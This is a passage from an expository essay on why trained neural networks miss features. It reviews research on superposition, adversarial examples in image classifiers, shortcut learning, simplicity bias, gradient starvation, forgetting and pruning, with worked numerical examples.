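When the correlation falls below −0.2, the trained network has a larger error than a network that ignores the review and always predicts the average. At −0.6, its error is more than twice as large. Training on the new films would lower the coefficient to 0.4 and bring the error back to 0.64, although the network would still detect only the acting.

A network that captured both features would predict the rating exactly at every correlation, so this kind of fragility comes from the missing feature. A network may also rely on a proxy when it has enough capacity to capture the real feature, which researchers call shortcut learning.

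### When a sum is enough

In the rating example, the network would lose nothing if its one dimension held x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁. This suggests an objection to the whole argument. A classifier only has to add up the evidence for each class, so it doesn't need to represent each feature separately. With two classes and a thousand independent features, each feature adds some amount to the log-odds of the first class, and a single number can hold the total.

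The same holds for evidence that isn't additive. With ten classes, the correct probabilities P(Y | X) amount to nine independent numbers, because they sum to 1. If a layer Z encodes these nine numbers, I(Y; X | Z) is zero, however many features the domain contains. A narrow layer near the output of a classifier therefore need not lose any information about the class.

Trained networks do add up evidence this way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave linear networks several pieces of evidence for each class and trained them to pick the class with the largest total. The networks stored all the evidence for a class along roughly the same direction, so the layer held one total per class. The networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy even though the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

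In this task, however, the pieces of evidence are given as separate numbers. An image classifier has to detect snouts, wheels and pupils in the pixels before it can add up what they imply, and detecting them takes nonlinear neurons. The toy model of Scherlis and colleagues shows the difference, because its target is also one sum, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ². If the target were Σ vᵢxᵢ, a single linear neuron would be enough for any number of features. With the squares, the network needs n neurons for n features. If it has fewer, the correct answer always depends on some combination of feature strengths that none of its neurons responds to.

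Adding up evidence also discards the individual contributions. A total of 3 in favour of "dog" could come from a clear snout or from several weaker signs, and a later layer cannot recover which from the total. This loss doesn't matter if the total goes straight to the output, but it does if a later layer has to combine one of the contributions with another feature. For example, irony reverses the meaning of praise but not of a plot summary, so a layer that adjusts for irony needs the evidence from praise kept separate.

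A classifier still loses information when it has too few neurons, even if features share them, to compute all the features whose evidence it should add up. The objection therefore rules out only the claim that a classifier must lose information whenever the domain has more features than a layer has dimensions.

### Correlations that are not in the data

Neurons that several features share avoid some of this loss, but they also change the function that the network computes. Scherlis and colleagues separate the two effects in their formula for the average loss:

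(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and vᵢ is its importance. The first term measures how far each feature's effect on the output is from its correct strength, which covers the true correlations in the data. The second term measures the hallucinated correlations, which come from products xᵢxⱼ.

In the earlier example with four features and two neurons, two features of importance 1 shared a neuron, and the total loss was 3.4. The first term of the formula accounts for 0.66 of this, because the network computed the shared features at reduced strength and ignored the least important feature. The other 2.78 comes from the hallucinated product.

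For a single input, this error can be large. Suppose the two features point in the same direction and both have the value 3. Their correct contribution to the output is 9 + 9 = 18, but the neuron they share, plus its part of the bias, gives 30.3. If one value is 3 and the other is −3, the correct contribution is still 18, but the network gives 0.3. If only one feature is present, with the value 3, the network gives 7.8 instead of 9, a much smaller error.

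Sharing still lowers the average loss, because at this kurtosis both features may be present together in fewer than 3 per cent of inputs. Scherlis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a network represents the true correlations better but also adds false ones. Dropping a feature, by contrast, makes the output less informative but does not make it depend on feature combinations that are irrelevant to the target.

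### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would still classify it correctly, but the network gets it wrong. One explanation is interference between features. Suppose the direction for fur has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 other features' directions. Changing each of those features by 0.02, with the right signs, changes the reading for fur by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, even though the fur itself hasn't changed. Ordinary photographs almost never contain such a combination, so training does little to prevent this error.

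Elhage and colleagues had observed this vulnerability in their toy networks but hesitated to draw conclusions about real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the connection in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were present. Networks that packed more features into each dimension were generally more vulnerable. Networks trained on both attacked and ordinary inputs (adversarial training) packed in fewer features.

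Vulnerability to attacks depends on more than how many features are packed into each dimension. It dropped for a while when the features formed pairs in opposite directions, and some networks were more vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension.

In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested how adversarial training affects superposition but not how superposition affects robustness, because they had no way to control superposition in such a network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. The reconstructions were better for adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This is suggestive at best, since activations that vary along fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, attacked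 photographs activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean ones did, as expected if attacks work through many small overlaps between features.

Stevinson and colleagues made a more precise prediction, using the directions of the classes in their linear networks to calculate the most effective small change. A standard search procedure found attacks that pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because the only way to change the network's prediction was to change which class really had the most evidence.

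Stevinson and colleagues then inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. With 2 dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how attacks changed the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded at that width, so a narrow last layer cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. Features may also interfere in earlier layers, but these experiments measured only the last one. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

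A rival account attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor a visible tail over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. On this account, the classifier is vulnerable because it has captured these predictive features, whether or not it is short of capacity.

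Their main experiment used deliberately mislabelled photographs.

1. They took each training photograph in CIFAR-10 and chose a new label for it, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. They changed the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They trained a new network on these photographs with their new labels, and tested it on unchanged photographs with correct labels.

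With randomly chosen new labels, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent by chance. In a second version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible signs of a dog always appeared with the same wrong label. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

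This is strong evidence that the changes contained real information about the classes, because accidental overlaps in one network would not teach another network to recognise cats in ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks are interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn something useful from them. Their reply is plausible because the best attack in Stevinson and colleagues' calculation also adds some real evidence for the target class and removes some for the original class. Interference may therefore still be part of what makes the changes effective, but the experiment rules out that the changes contain nothing else.

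In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained useful. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a considerably more robust classifier. This result fits the data account, but superposition also predicts it, because a network has less need to pack features together when fewer of them are useful.

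The two accounts are compatible, and Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how the network stores a feature. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to those that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Their experiments with narrow layers partly test the two accounts, because the amount of superposition changed while the data stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, the average overlap between class directions was 0.61 with 2 dimensions and 0.12 with 10. The overlaps shaped the attacks, but this does not show how much of the classifiers' vulnerability came from them.

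### Information for a limited observer

The excess loss I(Y; X | Z) compares the network with an ideal predictor that can compute any function of the input. By this standard, feature detectors add no information, because no function of the pixels can contain more information about the label than the pixels themselves (the data processing inequality from information theory). Yet a linear classifier does much better with a good set of features than with raw pixels.

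Xu and colleagues resolve this by measuring information relative to the set V of available predictors. The V-information from X to Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), the amount by which knowing X lowers the best loss achievable with predictors in V. If V contains all predictors, this is ordinary mutual information. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) likewise describes mutual information as the fall in expected log loss for the best possible classifier. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, V-information is the variance that a linear regression explains. In the rating example with a correlation of 0.6, the acting alone explains 2.56 of the total variance of 3.2.

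Computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text for someone with unlimited computing power, but almost none for an ordinary reader. Decrypting it makes the information usable. In the review example, wording and irony together give a single linear layer only 0.714 bits of usable information about the label. Adding the output of the neuron ReLU(A + B − 1) raises this to the full 1 bit, even though that output depends only on wording and irony.

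Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the layers that come after it. The additional neuron is worth 0.286 bits to a linear layer but nothing to a deeper network that can compute the same combination itself. We also can't infer how many features a classifier lacks from its total excess loss, because it might have all the necessary features in a form that its last layers cannot use.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also measure information for a limited observer, but they divide it into structure the observer can learn and content that looks random to it. They choose, from all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a given time limit, the one that minimises program length plus expected log loss on the data, both in bits. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy.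 For classification, a conditional version counts only the length of the program that predicts labels from inputs and its loss on those labels.

What counts as random then depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key of k bits into a much longer sequence of n bits. The sequence has only k bits of ordinary entropy, because the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, the sequence has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The ironic reviews are a much milder case. They follow a strict rule but look random to a network that cannot detect irony.

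Finzi and colleagues note that one could limit memory instead of time, or allow only the functions that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. The second option is close to what Arpit and colleagues call effective capacity. With such a limit, the contribution of any feature that the network could never capture counts as randomness.

The definition also implies that the best program detects a feature only if doing so saves more bits across the dataset than the detector adds to the program. Suppose an irony detector adds a million bits and saves 0.286 bits per review. The best program then includes it only if the dataset has more than about 3.5 million reviews. With fewer, it treats irony as noise even if it has plenty of time to detect it. Ordinary training does not minimise program length, so a real network might learn to recognise irony from far fewer reviews or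 still miss it after far more.

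## Features lost in training although the network could hold them

Even when a network has enough capacity for a feature, it can fail to learn the feature during training, or learn it and later lose it. These cases are exceptions to the argument's assumption that a feature is missing because the network had no room for it. Sometimes a network even relies on a feature that predicts the label less well than one it doesn't use, which we would not expect if features were ranked by utility.

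### Interference from common tasks

At each step, training computes the gradient, which lists how the loss on the current batch responds to a small change in each weight. In the linear mixture of tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, a batch with rare-task examples turns the shared encoder slightly towards the features of that task. The batches of common examples that follow turn it back. This is gradient interference, and Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how hard the common tasks can pull:

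‖G‖ ≤ 2√(λ₁δ).

Here G is the gradient of the common tasks' combined loss, and λ₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature. The residual δ is the total utility of the common features that the encoder does not yet capture. As the network fits the common tasks, δ shrinks and the limit falls with it. In the earlier example, the four common features have utilities of 0.920, 0.230, 0.102 and 0.058. An encoder with only the first leaves a residual of 0.39, so the pull can be as large as 1.20. With the best three the limit is 0.46, and with all four it is zero. The actual pull is often smaller than the limit. It is zero when the encoder holds exactly the best common features for its width, and it returns when a rare-task update disturbs them.

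In a companion result, the condition for a rare feature to survive is that its utility πᵣλᵣ exceeds μ_N, the utility of the weakest common feature that a network of width N would otherwise hold. In the example, the main rare feature meets this condition at width 4 but not at width 3, which agrees with the ranking by utility.

In the linear model, training therefore enforces a capacity limit through interference. An experiment can show that training itself loses features only if it changes something that doesn't affect which encoder is best.

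Huang and colleagues varied the timing of the rare task's examples while keeping their overall frequency fixed. They withheld the task for G steps and then put all the examples it had missed into a single batch. If the rare task makes up about 0.06 per cent of the data and a batch has 512 examples, this means about 20 rare examples in every 64th batch, or about 390 in every 1,280th. The best encoder is the same in both cases, but the trained networks captured less of the rare task when the gaps were longer. This held at every width, though narrow networks lost far more. In a narrow network, the signal for the rare task rose with each batch that contained rare examples and fell back to almost nothing before the next one. A wide network kept part of the signal, and the next such batch added to it.

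To see how fast the forgetting can be, suppose a rare batch has turned a single neuron by a small angle from the common feature towards the rare one. Each training step on a common batch then multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 82 per cent of the angle remains after 10 such steps, 13 per cent after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000.

Forgetting may not be the only reason long gaps did harm. Huang and colleagues capped the size of each gradient and used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each step by the size of recent gradients. Both settings make one large dose of rare examples move the weights less than many small doses would. Still, they directly observed the signal falling between injections, and neither setting accounts for that fall.

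### Two invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly available language models. They trained five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They inserted two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain already. They assigned each of 100 random tokens a number from 0 to 99, but never showed the models these numbers.

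An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two fixed tokens, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose number is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so a model that had only memorised answers would fail. The frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

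Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and were also highly accurate on new pairs. In the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies progressed from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones. Huang and colleagues also varied the timing by inserting N comparison examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100, which kept the total unchanged. Small gaps had almost no effect on the task's loss, but large ones clearly raised it.

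The researchers also looked for the features that a model needs for each task. A model that had learned to compare tokens stored the order of all 100 along a single direction in its first layer. When the researchers replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the answer changed as predicted 96 per cent of the time, which shows that the model used this direction. For addition, successful models represented the numbers as a set of waves with different periods, called Fourier modes. Larger models and models that had seen the tasks more often contained more of these features, and the presence of the features correlated closely with accuracy on new pairs.

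To study the gradients, Huang and colleagues inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and examined the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. They computed the direction in which training on the task alone would change these neurons, and used cosine similarity to compare it with the change each batch would produce. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. When a batch contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million one, and it varied widely between batches in the 20-million one. The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction in the 20-million model, but only 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion one.

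Huang and colleagues interpret this as less interference in larger models. In their measurements, ordinary text did disturb the task's neurons much more in the small model. But the average was positive, which means that ordinary text pushed those neurons slightly towards the task, so the average alone is not evidence that it undid what the model had learned. Better evidence for their interpretation is that the larger models kept more of their improvement on the task between injections.

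Results at different task frequencies suggest that the small models could have held the rare task. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the comparison task when they had the same loss on ordinary text. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. A small model can apparently compare the tokens without becoming noticeably worse at ordinary text, so it seems to fail at the lower frequency because of training.

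However, this doesn't rule out a strict capacity limit. One example per batch is one in about 4 million tokens. Choosing correctly between two answers instead of guessing lowers the loss on that example by at most 0.69, and the average loss by less than 0.0000002. If dropping the task improved predictions for ordinary text by more than that, it would lower the average loss, and nobody could measure so small a difference.

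Huang and colleagues offer a partial explanation of what larger models gain, and they regard what a network can express and how efficiently it uses data as complementary explanations. They did not test larger language models or models trained for unusually long. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so much rarer tasks might behave differently.

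### Forgetting with and without spare room

Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on English and Spanish, then continued with Spanish alone. Such training normally makes a model worse at its earlier task. To prevent this, they had the model generate text from what it had already learned, and penalised any change in its predictions on that text while it trained on Spanish. This almost eliminated the forgetting, so the model evidently had room for both the old material and the new.

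The penalty failed for a model first trained close to saturation. This model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at what it had learned before, and the strength of the penalty just set the balance between the two. If a lost feature survives when old material stays in the training mix, interference probably caused the loss. If keeping the feature always makes the network worse at something else, the network may be full.

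A feature can also seem lost when the network still holds it but later layers no longer read it correctly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as changes to a feature's direction in a layer. The direction can turn towards those of other features, or it can shrink. Both changes may reduce the feature's capacity, and later layers cannot recover the information lost this way. But if the direction turns without overlapping more with others, the information is still there, and performance can be restored by adjusting the later layers, which still read along the old direction.

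Masip and colleagues also work out when a new task changes an old feature at all. In their toy model, a readout adds up the stored features to predict a label. While the network trains on a new task, the direction of feature i changes in proportion to

Σⱼ γⱼσᵢⱼ − βᵢ.

Here γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, σᵢⱼ is the average product of features i and j in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i and the new label. If feature i never occurs in the new data, both terms are zero and its direction stays as it is, unless training uses weight decay, a common setting that slowly fades it by shrinking all weights a little at every step. The worst case is a feature that occurs often in the new data but counts towards the opposite label.

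This suggests that the linear mixture of Huang and colleagues exaggerates interference for sparse features. Every input in that mixture has a random value along every feature direction, including those of the rare task. In examples of the common task, the values along the rare task's directions are noise, which training removes from the encoder. A photograph of a car contains no slit pupil, so training on it does not push the encoder to discard the pupil's direction in this way. This protection is incomplete in a real classifier, where the pupil detector depends on earlier layers that also process cars. Masip and colleagues indeed found that adding layers made forgetting worse.

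Newly learned rare features seem particularly easy to lose. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained toy networks on a sequence of tasks, mixing in some earlier examples, and tracked the length of each feature's direction and its overlap with others. Features with short directions and a lot of overlap faded fastest, while those with long directions lasted well even when they overlapped heavily. A feature that the network has seen only a few times is likely to have a short direction, so it may be lost before that direction grows long enough to last. The exact shape of this relation means little, because it comes from fitting polynomials of up to the tenth degree to toy data.

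### Simple features in place of better ones

All of these features compete with other tasks, but a network can also ignore a feature within a single task because an easier one is available. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning result from shortcuts, which are features that work on the training data and on similar test data but fail elsewhere. For example, classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mostly on an object's texture, while people rely on its shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Networks of the same kind rely more on shape after training on suitably altered photographs, so the preference for texture isn't caused by the networks being too small to detect shapes.

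One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using datasets in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was. Each input was a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. One of the numbers was negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict the label perfectly.

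Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on this data and then shuffled parts of the input between examples. Shuffling all 49 banded numbers had no effect on the predictions, but shuffling the simple number lowered accuracy to chance. A network with 2,000 neurons behaved the same way when the data had 249 banded numbers. But when the researchers removed the simple number from the data, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using the banded ones, trained on no more examples than before.

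They repeated the experiment with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change the networks' outputs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The feature losses described so far did not hurt the networks' performance on their training distribution. Once a network uses the digit, the vehicle adds no information about the label, so its utility is zero. The vehicle matters only if the digit is later missing or misleading.

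Results on a noisy version of the data are much harder to reconcile with the argument. In this version the simple number predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while each of the other numbers, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks with 100 to 300 neurons per layer used only the simple number and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. Without that number in the data, the same networks reached 100 per cent.

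Lack of capacity cannot explain this result. If we take a network trained without the noisy number and add that number as an input with a weight of zero, we get a network for the full data. It has the same size and makes no errors, so training missed a better setting of the weights. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and none helped, though they don't claim that no setting would.

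Memorisation helps to explain why the networks learned only the noisy number. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 99.9 per cent, so they had memorised most of the examples that the noisy number would misclassify, and little error was left from which to learn the bands. Memorisation has the same role in Allen-Zhu and Li's account of duplicate features. Here, however, ensembles did not recover the missing features, because every network learned the simplest one.

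Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Each input has one simple number, one number with three bands, and noise everywhere else. After training, the weights on the simple number are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded number, where d is the length of the input. The weights on the banded number hardly move from their starting values, even in networks with far more neurons than the task needs.

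All this evidence comes from artificial data. According to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers chose such data because there is no general definition of a feature. Later work extends the idea to more realistic cases, though with less control:

- *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even if the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because the model finds one group's examples more complex.
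- *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the bias in CLIP, a family of large image models, where a stronger bias goes with more sensitivity to coarse patterns. Whether that helps depends on the task.
- *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks often prefer simple solutions although they can express more complex ones.

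If larger networks share the bias, recovering a complex feature may take more data rather than more neurons. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and the labels, much as Finzi and colleagues do in defining epiplexity. As with the irony detector, a complex feature lengthens the description of the model, so it shortens the total only when the dataset is large enough. Networks should therefore move from shortcuts to complex features as the data grows.

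The theory also predicts the reverse problem, where a network trained on enough data may start to use complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere. It would not have used these cues if the dataset had been smaller.

### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy gives a more specific reason why an easy feature can stop a network from learning another. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. Once fur alone has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99 for a photograph of a cat, the photograph has a fiftieth of its former influence, and the network can learn very little from the slit pupil also visible in it.

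*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of less frequent ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed it in a network with 500 hidden neurons that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

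The network had room for the curved boundary, since it had learned one just before the groups moved apart. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to bring the boundary back.

For the general case, Pezeshki and colleagues analyse networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Each feature j has a strength sⱼ in the data, and the trained network has a response zⱼ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

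dz₂/ds₁² < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two classes and two features if feature 1 is the stronger one and the training examples link the two weakly. The proof takes the width to infinity, so a shortage of neurons plays no part in it.

The analysis also suggests a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ is the list of the network's scores. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, so the examples keep some influence on training.

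Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits that the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network using shape alone could get at most 75 per cent right. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7 per cent after ordinary training and 68.4 per cent after training with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On blank coloured images, both networks were right only 9.4 per cent of the time, as we would expect if they followed the misleading colour. The same network can therefore hold both colour and shape. However, the researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what the method would achieve in practice.

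They also trained ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training images, and ordinary training gave 94.6 per cent accuracy overall but 40.4 per cent on the worst group. With a version of the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2 per cent, but overall accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent. That fall makes this case less clear, because it could come from the penalty itself or from a real trade-off between features.

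When common examples lose their influence on training, the network may learn a missing feature or fail to learn it, depending on which examples contain that feature. In their work on interference, Huang and colleagues find that rare features survive once the common examples exert little influence. Pezeshki and colleagues, who study starvation, find that features go unlearned for the same reason. If a cat's slit pupil appears mainly in close-ups that the network still gets wrong, those close-ups keep their influence, and it helps that other examples have lost theirs. But the examples that could teach the pupil have little influence if they are mainly photographs that the network already classifies by fur.

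### Features that are easier to extract

How easy a feature is to learn depends partly on the network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two common image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify synthetic images of shapes with different colours and textures. They then tested how well a single linear layer could decode each property from the networks' upper layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented shape better than texture.

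This order matched how easily the properties could be read from networks with random weights. Training even made shape harder to read from some layers of AlexNet. The same network represented shape very well when only shape predicted the label, so it was able to learn it. Hermann and Lampinen also built a dataset with an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, and a harder one, which requires computing an exclusive-or. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the harder one even though the easy feature predicted the label less well.

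In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easy it is to extract. They varied each independently and compared every network with a statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Even the optimal classifier gives some weight to a less predictive feature, so they counted only reliance beyond that as shortcut bias.

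In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18 on images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape partly predicting the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. Larger size in the image alone made a feature more available to the network. This may be one reason why classifiers use backgrounds, which fill more of a photograph than the object does.

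In experiments with lists of 100 numbers, the better feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut than shallow ones, and purely linear networks, which can express far less, had little bias. This suggests that the networks did not neglect the better feature for lack of capacity, since adding layers should then have reduced the bias.

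### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a classifier ignores slit pupils. The table shows how we would expect several changes to training to affect this if the cause is a lack of room, interference, or an easier feature. The last column covers both starvation and simplicity bias.

| Change | No room | Interference | Easier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the feature alone | Learned | Learned | Learned |
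| Train longer | Still missing | Usually still missing | Usually still missing |
| Enlarge the network | Learned | Learned | Often still missing |
| Make the feature more frequent | Learned, but something else gets worse | Learned, with little other loss | Still missing if the easier feature is present too |
| Spread the same rare examples more evenly | Little change | Better | Little change |

Training on the feature alone shows whether the network can detect it and whether the data contains enough examples, but not whether the network can hold it together with everything else. The narrow networks of Huang and colleagues could learn a feature when trained on it alone, but lacked the capacity to hold it with the rest.

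Longer training is a poor test of why a network lacks a feature. It made no difference to the linear networks of Huang and colleagues, even over a million steps, or to the curved boundary of Pezeshki and colleagues. If longer training does help, the network was just slow to learn the feature. For example, some OLMo models solved new addition problems only long after they had memorised the old ones.

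Testing a larger network is more informative when the feature is still missing. If a network several times as wide still doesn't capture the pupil, but can learn it when it is the only feature to learn, an easier feature probably kept the network from learning it. If the wider network does capture the pupil, the smaller one may have missed it because of either a lack of room or interference.

Showing a feature more often in training can reveal whether the network had no room for it or saw it too rarely, provided that one also measures the other features. If the network is full, learning to detect the pupil from more frequent examples displaces another feature. That loss may be too small to notice, as the calculation for OLMo shows, so the test is weak for very rare features. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency could take fewer resources than enlarging the model to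 teach it. When the network misses a feature because it relies on an easier one, the kind of example matters more than the number. A thousand close-ups without fur would force the network to use a cat's eyes, while a thousand more photographs of whole cats would add little.

Before any of these tests, one has to check that the feature is really absent. Shah and colleagues measured what the networks' outputs depend on. A feature that doesn't affect the output may still be present in an earlier layer, and retraining the last layer could make use of it.

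The strongest evidence that a network had room for a feature it missed is another network of the same size that has the feature and an equal or lower loss on the same data. Distillation, replay, or starting from weights that already detect the pupil may produce such a network. Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset provides this evidence, because the better network has the same architecture and makes no errors. The celebrity photographs do not, because the network that recognised blond men was less accurate overall. Failing to find such a network is weak evidence that room was lacking, because the search relies on the same kind of training that missed the feature.

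## What happens when real networks are made smaller or larger

If limited capacity decides which features a network has, shrinking the network should remove the least useful ones first, and enlarging it should add the next most useful ones. Researchers can get a smaller network by training one from scratch or by compressing a trained one. A small network trained from scratch divides its capacity among features as it learns, whereas compression damages features the network already has, so it mainly shows which features best withstand damage.

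The usual methods of compression are pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits.

### Pruned image classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues asked whether pruned classifiers with nearly the same average accuracy as unpruned ones also make the same predictions. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and removed the smallest weights in stages during training so that the remaining weights could adjust. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, then tested whether the accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

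| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so the result for 30 per cent pruning means little. The counts in the later rows are well above that. Some of these classes did better than average after pruning and some did worse, but the losses were larger and affected fewer classes.

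Hooker and colleagues also identified the individual images that pruning affected, those where the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 full ones. At 90 per cent pruning, about a tenth of the test images were affected. In a study with 85 people, 44 per cent of a sample of affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of the other images. A network with too little capacity would plausibly lose such distinctions first. But 20 per cent of the affected images also had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others, and the full networks classified only 40 per cent of affected images correctly. If 30 full networks are almost evenly split on an image, a slight disturbance changes the majority, whether or not pruning removed a particular feature.

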